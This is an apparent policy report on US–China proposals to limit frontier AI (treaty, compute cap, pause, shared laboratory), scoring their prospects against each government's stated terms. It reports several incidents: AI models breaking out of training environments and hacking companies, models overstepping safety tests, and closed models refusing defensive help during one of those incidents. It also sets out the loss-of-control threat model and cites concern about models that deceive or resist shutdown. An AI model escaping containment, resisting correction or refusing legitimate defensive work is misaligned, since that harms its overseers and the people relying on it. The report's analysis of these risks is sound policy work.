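# Ambitious proposals for US–China cooperation on frontier AI risk, and whether they are overrated

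## What is being proposed, and how to judge it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the few companies that make them are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google), and the rest are largely Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot and others). Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some of the people who run these companies have proposed that the United States and China jointly limit the technology through a treaty, a ceiling on computing power, a pause, or a single laboratory under joint control. The two governments have taken up none of these ideas, but they have agreed on smaller measures, chiefly a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. It is hard to settle whether the large proposals are overrated, partly because people mean several different things by the word.

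### The risks

The most ambitious proposals aim to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for this concern in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An automated training process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs look right, rather than engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a situation unlike its training, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Many companies aim to build systems that surpass people at every cognitive task. If such a system pursued goals its makers didn't intend, and could resist correction, the mistake might be permanent. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Scher and colleagues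 cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more once AI can outperform people at all tasks.

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 made the worry less abstract. Dylan Welch recounts in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* that in July a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 later overstepped the limits of safety tests. People could still shut the models down in all of these cases, so none was a full loss of control, but they happened to both American and Chinese developers.

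Misuse is a nearer danger. Criminals, terrorists or states could use a model to attack computer networks or to develop biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that the company would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution essay *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) treats that announcement as the turning point in the effort to restart talks between the two governments.

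Military AI adds a risk of accidents. A system that misreads an adversary's movements, or responds faster than commanders can think, could start a clash that neither government wanted. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping touched on this risk in Shenzhen in November 2026, where they agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

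These dangers call for different remedies. A hotline between Washington and Beijing helps when one side misreads what the other's aircraft are doing, but it does nothing to contain a model inside a company's data centre. A halt to frontier development is mainly meant to prevent loss of control. Scher and colleagues argue that it would also reduce the other dangers, so people who don't fear rogue AI might still support it.

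### Why these two countries

The United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated computing power ("compute") used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which draws on a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the biggest American owners. Chinese developers can use somewhat more than this because they also rent capacity in data centres abroad, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026. Chinese factories cannot close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of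 AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026.

The US lead in chips has not produced a comparable lead in models. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The core of the case for a bilateral deal is that one country's restraint gains so little time. They also argue, though this is less often repeated, that a deal between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would stop working, probably within a couple of years, as developers in a third country caught up. They expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could get nearly every other state to join, or suppress AI development in those that refused. They base this on the two countries' general influence, which no one has tested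 on AI.

### The large proposals and the small ones

In this report, a *maximal ask* is a proposal that would bind both countries to limit their own frontier AI or hand control of it to a joint body. These proposals fall into four groups.

A treaty to stop the development of superintelligence would bar the United States and China, and eventually all other countries, from building AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field until they can do so safely. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full text. Their draft would put an Executive Council of the two countries in charge, and the halt might last decades.

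A joint compute cap would legally limit the compute used in one training run, or held by one owner or country. The limit is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A cap is attractive because frontier training takes thousands of costly, specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle find and count.

A coordinated pause would temporarily stop frontier development, while pacing, a milder version, would slow it so that safety work could keep up. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for pacing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed.

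A shared frontier laboratory would move the most advanced AI work from rival companies into one project that both governments control. Its supporters hope this would end the race, since neither side could fall behind a laboratory it partly owned.

The families of proposals overlap. For example, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and this compute cap is meant to support a very long pause. But a person can favour one family without the others, and the case for each depends on different facts.

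A *modest measure* limits neither country's AI development. The clearest examples are the alert channel for serious incidents and the exchange of model-testing methods, both of which Bessent described before the Shenzhen meeting (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to stay at this level. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, each side shares what it has learned about a risk and then does what it thinks wise, without making its restraint depend on the other's.

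Some proposals are hard to classify as modest or maximal, a distinction that depends on what a proposal restricts rather than how hard it would be to negotiate. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. This is a maximal proposal because it limits what each country may build. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes that the governments define red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation. These count as modest because they restrict the use of AI rather than its development, even though MacCarthy and Schonander think they exceed what the next round of talks can deliver.

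Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. The White House therefore announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council's text on the same agreement has "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The dialogue is about ordinary AI and has no special connection with the proposed treaty on superintelligence.

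### What "overrated" means

A proposal is overrated when people believe it has a better chance of adoption, or would have a larger effect, than the evidence supports. Showing this requires establishing both what its supporters expect and what the evidence warrants.

A proposal can be undesirable without being overrated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would forgo benefits of AI, open some paths to authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and hurt industry and financial markets. A reader who finds these drawbacks unacceptable has a reason to oppose the treaty, but not evidence that its supporters misjudge its prospects.

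A proposal can be unlikely to be adopted without being overrated. Scher and colleagues write that "there does not yet exist the political will" for their agreement and offer it as an end goal for policy, so pointing out that the will is missing does not refute them. A low chance can also be worth pursuing when the stakes are high enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty would remove a 10% risk of human extinction and has a one in a hundred chance of adoption. It would then lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save eight million lives in expectation in a world of eight billion people. The figure falls to eight thousand if the chance is one in a hundred thousand, and to zero if governments would sign and then cheat successfully. The case for such a treaty therefore depends on estimates of both its chance of adoption and its effectiveness, and supporters who are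 frank about the first may still overrate the second. Scher and colleagues are more confident about effectiveness. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments implemented it today, though they add that advances in AI could weaken it.

### Five tests

Each proposal gets a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of five tests, based on documents such as official statements, statutes and published estimates. Together, the scores give a rough measure of how likely the proposal is to be adopted. The scale was created for this report. No government or research institute uses it, and another author might set the thresholds differently.

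| Test | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit with Beijing's stated terms | Beijing has rejected it | Beijing has said nothing clear, or has attached a condition | Beijing has endorsed it |
| 2. Fit with the White House's stated terms | The White House has rejected it | The White House has said nothing clear, or has attached a condition | The White House has endorsed it |
| 3. Whether the United States could bind itself | It needs a treaty vote or a new law, and the votes are not in sight | The president could begin alone, but it needs Congress to last | The president's existing powers are enough |
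| 4. Whether the costs fall evenly | One country gives up far more and gets little in return | Costs differ, but the deal compensates the loser, or experts dispute who loses | Costs are about equal, or trivial for both |
| 5. Whether existing means could check compliance | Checking needs tools or access that do not yet exist | Existing means would catch large breaches and miss smaller ones | Each side can see for itself |

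The third test does not apply to China because its leadership does not need an independent legislature to approve its commitments. Doubts about China tend to be about whether it would keep an agreement, which the fifth test covers.

The chip figures matter for the fourth test. The country with more chips gives up more under an identical ceiling, while the country that is behind gives up more under a freeze at present levels, because the freeze makes a temporary disadvantage permanent. Any limit involves choosing which country gives up more, although side payments might soften the effect.

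For the fifth, "existing means" includes satellite images, intelligence work, customs records and on-site inspections. It excludes the tamper-resistant on-chip monitors that Scher and colleagues want, because engineers still have to develop them.

A total out of ten makes proposals easy to compare, but it can mislead. Adding the scores assumes that a high score on one test can offset a low score on another, as if great enthusiasm in Beijing could make up for a flat refusal in Washington. In practice, any one of these obstacles can prevent an agreement, so the lowest score matters as much as the total. A proposal that scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0 totals eight points, but its prospects are probably worse than those of a proposal that scores 1 on every test.

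The 1963 hotline, an emergency teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, illustrates the scale. Moscow's chief negotiator had accepted the link by April 1963, at a conference that had made no progress on disarmament or a nuclear test ban, according to N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest* (2). Washington had proposed the link a year earlier (2). The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) took effect the day it was signed, with no wait for a Senate vote (2), and each government paid for its own end of the cable and half of the stretch between London and Helsinki (2). Each side tested the line every hour, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*, so they would soon have noticed a fault (2). The total is ten, and the lowest score is 2.

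A modest measure can pass every test and still leave the gravest risk unchanged, so each proposal's effect needs its own assessment. The hotline let the United States explain its fleet movements to Moscow during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, as the State Department's history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* records. But it did not remove any warheads from either arsenal.

The first two tests also depend on what governments say in public, which may be a bargaining position. In July 1962 Moscow offered better communications only as an inseparable part of its disarmament programme. That would have scored a 1 on the scale above, but Moscow changed its position within nine months, after the Cuban missile crisis. Positions on AI can move faster. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5. MacCarthy and Schonander report that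 it had lifted the restriction by mid-July. Officials within one government also disagree, as Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did over chip controls in November.

A zero on either of these tests is easier to change than a zero on the fifth, because a president can quickly reverse a policy but cannot produce a missing inspection technology by decree. The scores describe positions in early December 2026. Trump and Xi had by then met three times that year and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

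## What Beijing has said it wants and will not accept

China has set out its position on AI mainly in a speech Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai in July 2026, an action plan from 2025, and the founding agreement of a new international organisation. Together they contain both commitments and aspirations. Here, a commitment is something China says it will do itself and that an outsider could later check, while an aspiration is something it says everyone ought to do.

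### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, told the World AI Conference that AI must always stay under human control and that governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also urged countries to encourage open source and to agree soon on a global framework based on consensus, with an important role for the United Nations. In the passage on safety, he said countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials use mainly for American restrictions on technology.

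Nearly all of this is aspiration. Xi usually says "we", meaning all countries, and he attached no threshold or deadline to any of the safety measures. The commitments near the end can be checked in 2031, but none of them concerns frontier models. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, set up AI centres with six regional groupings such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

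Xi was a little more specific at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese readout quoted in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, he said the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He was offering to cooperate on how people use AI, which leaves open whether China would limit what its companies build. Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Nothing in the remarks Stan quotes from Xi supports the claim that China agreed.

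### The 2025 action plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers safety in the tenth of its thirteen points. That point lists prompt risk assessment, stricter management of riskier systems, a system for testing models, shared information about threats and an emergency response. These overlap with the incident alerts and exchange of testing methods that Bessent described a year later, so the American negotiators' ideas were already familiar to Beijing.

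The plan contains no commitments in the sense above. Most of its sentences begin "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage", and they give no dates, quantities or responsible body. The plan is useful as evidence of which ideas Chinese officials were willing to endorse.

Several of those ideas fit badly with a maximal ask. The plan favours faster construction of data centres and computing power around the world, fewer barriers to technology, and open sharing of technical resources. It mentions joint laboratories as a way for leading countries to help poorer ones, not as a way to combine the most advanced American and Chinese research. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments issued a further plan. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), it includes measures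 to improve access to computing power and promote open-source development. A government with these priorities could still accept a compute cap that applied only to the largest training runs, but that would be a change of direction.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its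 New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement in November and that the Foreign Ministry by then counted 38 founding members.

WAICO is the firmest of the three commitments, since China has signed and ratified a treaty to create the institution and will host its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarizes the aims as promoting cooperation and governance and keeping AI's development healthy, orderly, safe and fair. The summary mentions no power to inspect a laboratory or restrict a model. In November the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the focus would be practical cooperation and helping developing countries build capacity.

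WAICO's membership also limits what it can do. No major Western democracy has joined (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), so it could not bind OpenAI or Anthropic even if its members wanted strict rules. It may give China a friendly audience for its views on governance, but the US and China could not use it to limit each other.

### The containment argument

Chinese officials and commentators often respond to American safety proposals with the same argument, which goes roughly as follows.

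Beijing's objections start with American export controls. During Trump's first term, Washington put Huawei and other firms on the Entity List, which restricts American sales to named companies. Fudan University describes the measures from that period as aimed at particular firms and transactions. Since 2022, the United States has restricted whole classes of advanced chips. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026), Beijing calls the controls an attempt to preserve American technological hegemony and concludes that Washington intends to hold China back.

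Rules that froze the present ranking, such as an immediate halt to frontier training in both countries, would make China's disadvantage permanent. They would have the same effect as the export controls, but with China's consent.

If that is right, safety arguments can be used to contain China. An American who cared only about staying ahead would have good reason to recommend a freeze and justify it by citing loss of control. Chinese officials cannot easily distinguish that person from someone sincerely worried about it. They have already watched Washington invoke national security to justify blacklists, as a column in Jewish World Review observes, and they fear it will use AI safety the same way. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, similarly warned at the UN Security Council in September 2026 against using safety to deny countries technology.

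Some Americans have made it easier to believe that AI safety and containment of China go together, because they openly call for both. Dario Amodei's September essay called for both slower AI development and tighter controls on China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that the controls would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". China's Foreign Ministry rebuked the essay, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations article went further in May. It recommended using export controls to widen the American lead and so force Beijing to take safety seriously, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026).

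The broadest version appeared on 16 September in Global Times, a tabloid belonging to the Communist Party's main newspaper. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports Chinese experts' view that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would do so. The article is state media quoting commentators, so it shows what the authorities are content to have published, but it isn't a government decision. The only Chinese official it quotes is Guo, who criticised "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition" without ruling a slowdown in or out.

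Qi's claim is too sweeping. It fits Amodei's essay fairly well, but Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their treaty and still want it. The containment argument is also incomplete, because some limits would not preserve the American lead. Under a common ceiling set near the present American level, Chinese companies could keep advancing while American ones waited, and an equal limit on total compute would constrain the United States more. The argument is therefore a good objection to a freeze at current levels and to rules that Americans write alone, but a poor one to limits in general.

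China's conduct is also contradictory. A Tsinghua University scholar, writing for the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, criticises Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while expanding sanctions, but also describes the two sides responding to each other in kind. For example, China's national vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

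### The conditions before the September talks

On 30 August 2026, a few weeks before the first AI talks of Trump's presidency, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published an attack on Anthropic. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as a frequent vehicle for official thinking and reports two conditions from the post. A People's Daily commentary on 1 June had already attached conditions to safety talks, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026).

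One of Beijing's conditions is to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which uses a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, quotes the distinction as one between a "genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", and Bloomberg's wording is almost the same. Bloomberg also quotes a sentence that the paper omits, which says the line "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties". Beijing was asking for a say in what counts as dangerous, as well as for a definition.

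The other condition is equal treatment. In the Geopolitechs translation, the United States must first "prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies". Bloomberg paraphrases this as a demand that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion. In the longer extract, the audits come up in a rhetorical question, and the auditors would examine the "identification mechanisms" of companies like Anthropic. Earlier in the post, Yuyuan Tantian (2026) repeats an accusation by China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sent users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without consent. So the audit demand seems to be at least partly about how American companies detect Chinese users, which has little to do with loss of control.

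The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has already mostly met the equality condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028, and the federal government has restricted American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones from its review framework. The argument is persuasive about the burden on American companies but less so about proof, because the federal framework is secret and an Illinois audit might not cover user identification.

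Although Washington had publicly satisfied neither condition, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in late September for what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI. The conditions look more like an opening position on what a substantive agreement would need than requirements for holding talks. The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal, apparently from the same post, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. For supporters of an ambitious deal, that proposal is more encouraging than anything in Xi's speech, but it carries much less authority.

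### China's record on arms control

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for how Beijing treats limits when it is behind. When the first Trump administration pressed China to join arms talks with Russia in 2020, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States came down to China's level. China had a few hundred warheads at the time, while the United States and Russia had several thousand each. Its arsenal had grown to around 600 by 2025, but the gap remains wide. Beijing never joined New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

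China has accepted other nuclear limits when they constrained it little. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and it signed the test ban in 1996, two months after its last test. This pattern suggests that Beijing would resist a freeze on AI but might consider an arrangement under which the United States gave up more. Fu's answer was in effect a request for equal ceilings. The comparison is imperfect because China is months behind in AI models but behind by a large multiple in chips, and it's unclear which gap Chinese negotiators would consider more important.

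Only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. Neither China nor the United States did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's delegate, Li Chijiang, said that weapons should stay under human control and that countries should stop pursuing absolute military advantage. The Chinese readout also says that China will keep bringing AI into its armed forces while avoiding an arms race.

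Jin Liang, a reporter at the party-run Beijing Daily, has explained the refusal, according to a summary by Geopolitechs. He says China objects to vague terms such as "responsible use" and to the lack of anything to offset the advantages of countries that started early. He adds that China is catching up fast and wants room to continue. The complaint about vagueness is hard to take at face value because China's own action plan is no more precise. The worry about early starters is more believable because China makes the same argument about nuclear weapons. Jin also says nobody knows how to verify rules about secret military systems, a reason that applies to both countries.

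### Why open-weight models matter

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed and sell access, while many Chinese companies give theirs away. The Center for American Progress calls this practice a centrepiece of Beijing's global AI strategy.

The commercial reasons stem partly from the chip shortage. A company without enough hardware to serve customers worldwide can still reach them if they run its model on their own machines. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the American frontier in 2026 while being free to download and much cheaper to run.

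Open models also help Beijing diplomatically. Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services, and Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials worry about Claude Mythos as an offensive weapon and ask why China cannot have access for normal purposes. At a UN dialogue in July, Beijing presented its cheap, open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, unexpectedly supported Beijing's case. He told the Security Council, Roytburg reports, that closed American models had refused to help his company fight off OpenAI's runaway agents because of the models' safeguards, so his team used an open Chinese model.

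This strategy conflicts with many proposals for controlling frontier AI. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall every copy, so a serious agreement would probably have to restrict some releases in advance. That would undermine the way Chinese companies compete, while only inconveniencing American companies with closed models. The CCTV-affiliated post objected specifically to American requests that China restrict model releases. Beijing's position may still change. According to the Center for American Progress, some experts took Xi's words about "secure and controllable" AI as a hint that he would restrict open models if they caused security problems.

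### Three readings of Beijing's position

Some observers think Beijing's concern about losing control of AI is sincere. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, collects the evidence. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, warned that AI might improve itself beyond human control, and discussed models that deceive people or resist shutdown. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The memo is advocacy, but it quotes officials and official bodies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also reports that Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks, which is harder to dismiss as rhetoric, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

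The Communist Party also has a selfish reason for concern, since an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Center for American Progress suggests that the party trusts itself to manage Chinese laboratories and fears American ones more. It is unclear from this reading what limit Beijing would accept on its own companies. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers also use "loss of control" in several senses, so people may agree on the phrase while disagreeing about the danger.

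A more suspicious view is that Beijing likes limits because it is behind and would use cooperation to catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues this, and Xi's requests lend it some support, since Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's top priorities for the September summit. Under one possible bargain, "chips for safety", Washington would relax the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Carnegie notes that the idea was turned down in 2024 and argues for refusing it again. But Chinese state media attacked American calls to slow down, which a country that wanted limits in order to catch up should have welcomed. That doesn't rule out the suspicious view, because Amodei had tied his slowdown to tighter chip controls, and Beijing has yet to respond to an offer without that condition.

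Beijing seems willing to talk almost anywhere. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023, and it has now opened a bilateral dialogue with Washington. Some still believe it will only work through the UN or bodies it leads, since the action plan makes the UN "the main channel" and WAICO has its seat in Shanghai. Whether Beijing would accept binding rules outside the UN is unknown, because nobody has offered it any on frontier AI.

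Sincere concern about AI risk best explains what Chinese officials say, while the concern with catching up better explains what they have refused. These explanations are compatible, since a government can fear runaway AI and also refuse terms that would keep it behind the United States.

### Terms Beijing could accept, and terms it has rejected

None of the official texts above endorses or rejects by name a compute cap, a pause, a treaty against superintelligence or a shared frontier laboratory. They are clearer about the terms on which China would deal.

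Beijing has endorsed some of the following and could plausibly accept the rest:

- Regular official talks about AI risks, which it has joined.
- Joint action against misuse, which Xi offered in September 2026.
- Shared information about threats, emergency response and model testing, all of which are in the 2025 plan.
- Human control over AI, including over nuclear weapons, to which Xi agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024.
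- A global framework that rests on consensus and gives the UN a central place.
- Joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that both sides consider dangerous. The evidence for this is state-affiliated media, and the rules would have to bind American companies equally.
- Narrow technical steps, such as exercises that simulate an AI incident. A Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China recommends these and calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic".

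It has rejected these, in words or by refusing to sign:

- Technology restrictions, such as chip export controls, that it regards as an abuse of national security.
- Safety boundaries that the American government or American companies draw alone. Here too the clearest statement comes from state-affiliated media, although Xi's objection to placing one country's security above others' points the same way.
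- Numerical nuclear limits alongside the United States and Russia while its own arsenal is much smaller.
- The February 2026 declaration on military AI.

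## What the White House has said it wants and will not accept

Washington sees the chip controls that Beijing calls containment as a safety policy. President Trump and his officials believe the best protection against dangerous AI is for the United States to stay ahead of China. This belief explains most of what they have offered and refused since 2025. It fits less well with their actions since the summer of 2026, when the same officials began to intervene in how American companies release their models.

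### The AI Action Plan

In January 2025 Trump signed an order making it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released that July, opens with a statement from Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. CIO Dive counted more than 90 proposed federal actions in the plan, covering innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad.

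The diplomacy section of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived by AGORA) leaves little room for shared limits. The White House complains that too many efforts at the UN, the G7 and similar bodies have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape surveillance standards. It wants American diplomats to argue for rules that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". For export controls, it prefers arrangements among allies and advises against relying only on treaty bodies.

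The White House plan acknowledges some risks, including that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Scher and colleagues conclude from this that developers should stop. The White House concluded that the government should pay for research into how models work and how to control them, so that the armed forces and other agencies could use AI more fully. It also chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, to lead in checking whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But it left the choice of whether to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer".

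### Why the lead counts as protection

Much of the plan follows from its claim that, because America leads, the dangers in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". American officials therefore see a new danger, such as a model that can find unknown software flaws, before an adversary has it, and can use the same model to repair their own systems in the meantime. A smaller lead leaves them less time, so a limit that slows American companies more than Chinese ones counts as a loss of security, even if it makes the models safer.

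Officials have applied this reasoning to different questions. PBS reported that in May 2026 Trump turned down a draft order on model testing because he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead". According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in November called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. He has also said of a slowdown, "We can't pause".

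The argument is strongest when the danger is a foreign government or a criminal with a powerful model, and much weaker when the danger is loss of control. The models that broke out of their training environment in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the companies that give America its lead, and a longer lead would not have contained them. The lead also provides little time if Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind.

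The argument also does not rule out every kind of limit. A freeze at present levels would preserve the US lead, so a White House that cared only about the lead could accept one if it trusted China to comply. A common ceiling would suit Beijing better because it would let Chinese companies catch up. Each government therefore has most reason to refuse the limits that the other could most easily accept. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues more broadly in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that "aggressive action together" is very difficult because both have declared AI vital to their competition.

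### Chips

If the lead is the main protection, slowing China is nearly as useful as speeding up America. The AI Action Plan accordingly treats denying adversaries advanced chips as a matter of national security. It suggests using features on the chips to confirm that none are in "countries of concern", and extending export controls to the components of chipmaking machines. It would also press allies to adopt the same controls, possibly with tariffs on those that refuse. The White House wants the location checks for enforcing its controls on China, but they could one day also help inspectors verify a compute cap that bound both countries.

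On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Renting had been a legal way around the ban on buying the best chips. Four days later, Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed" and that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply, and he thought they were "probably many years behind".

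The H200 licences do not fit the theory well, because a government that regarded every Chinese gain in compute as a security loss would not license any sales. The White House evidently weighs the lead against other things, including trade. The president can also raise or lower the ceiling, which gives Washington something to bargain with if it chooses to. So far it has used the ceiling to restrain China without accepting any equivalent restraint on American companies.

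The controls may also protect the lead less than officials hope. Feith (2026), who supports them, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that reports of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. An expert comment in Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls used alone will largely fail to slow China or give American developers more time, and that smuggling is only part of the reason.

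### The June 2026 order

Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos in April 2026 raised the possibility that a private company could release a model able to break into government systems. The White House drafted an executive order in response and planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives. Trump cancelled the event, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry figures (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but the version Trump signed on 2 June, without a ceremony, gives it 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

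The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up the review in three steps. First, agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Finally, the developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. Those partners can use the early access to strengthen important systems such as power grids and banks.

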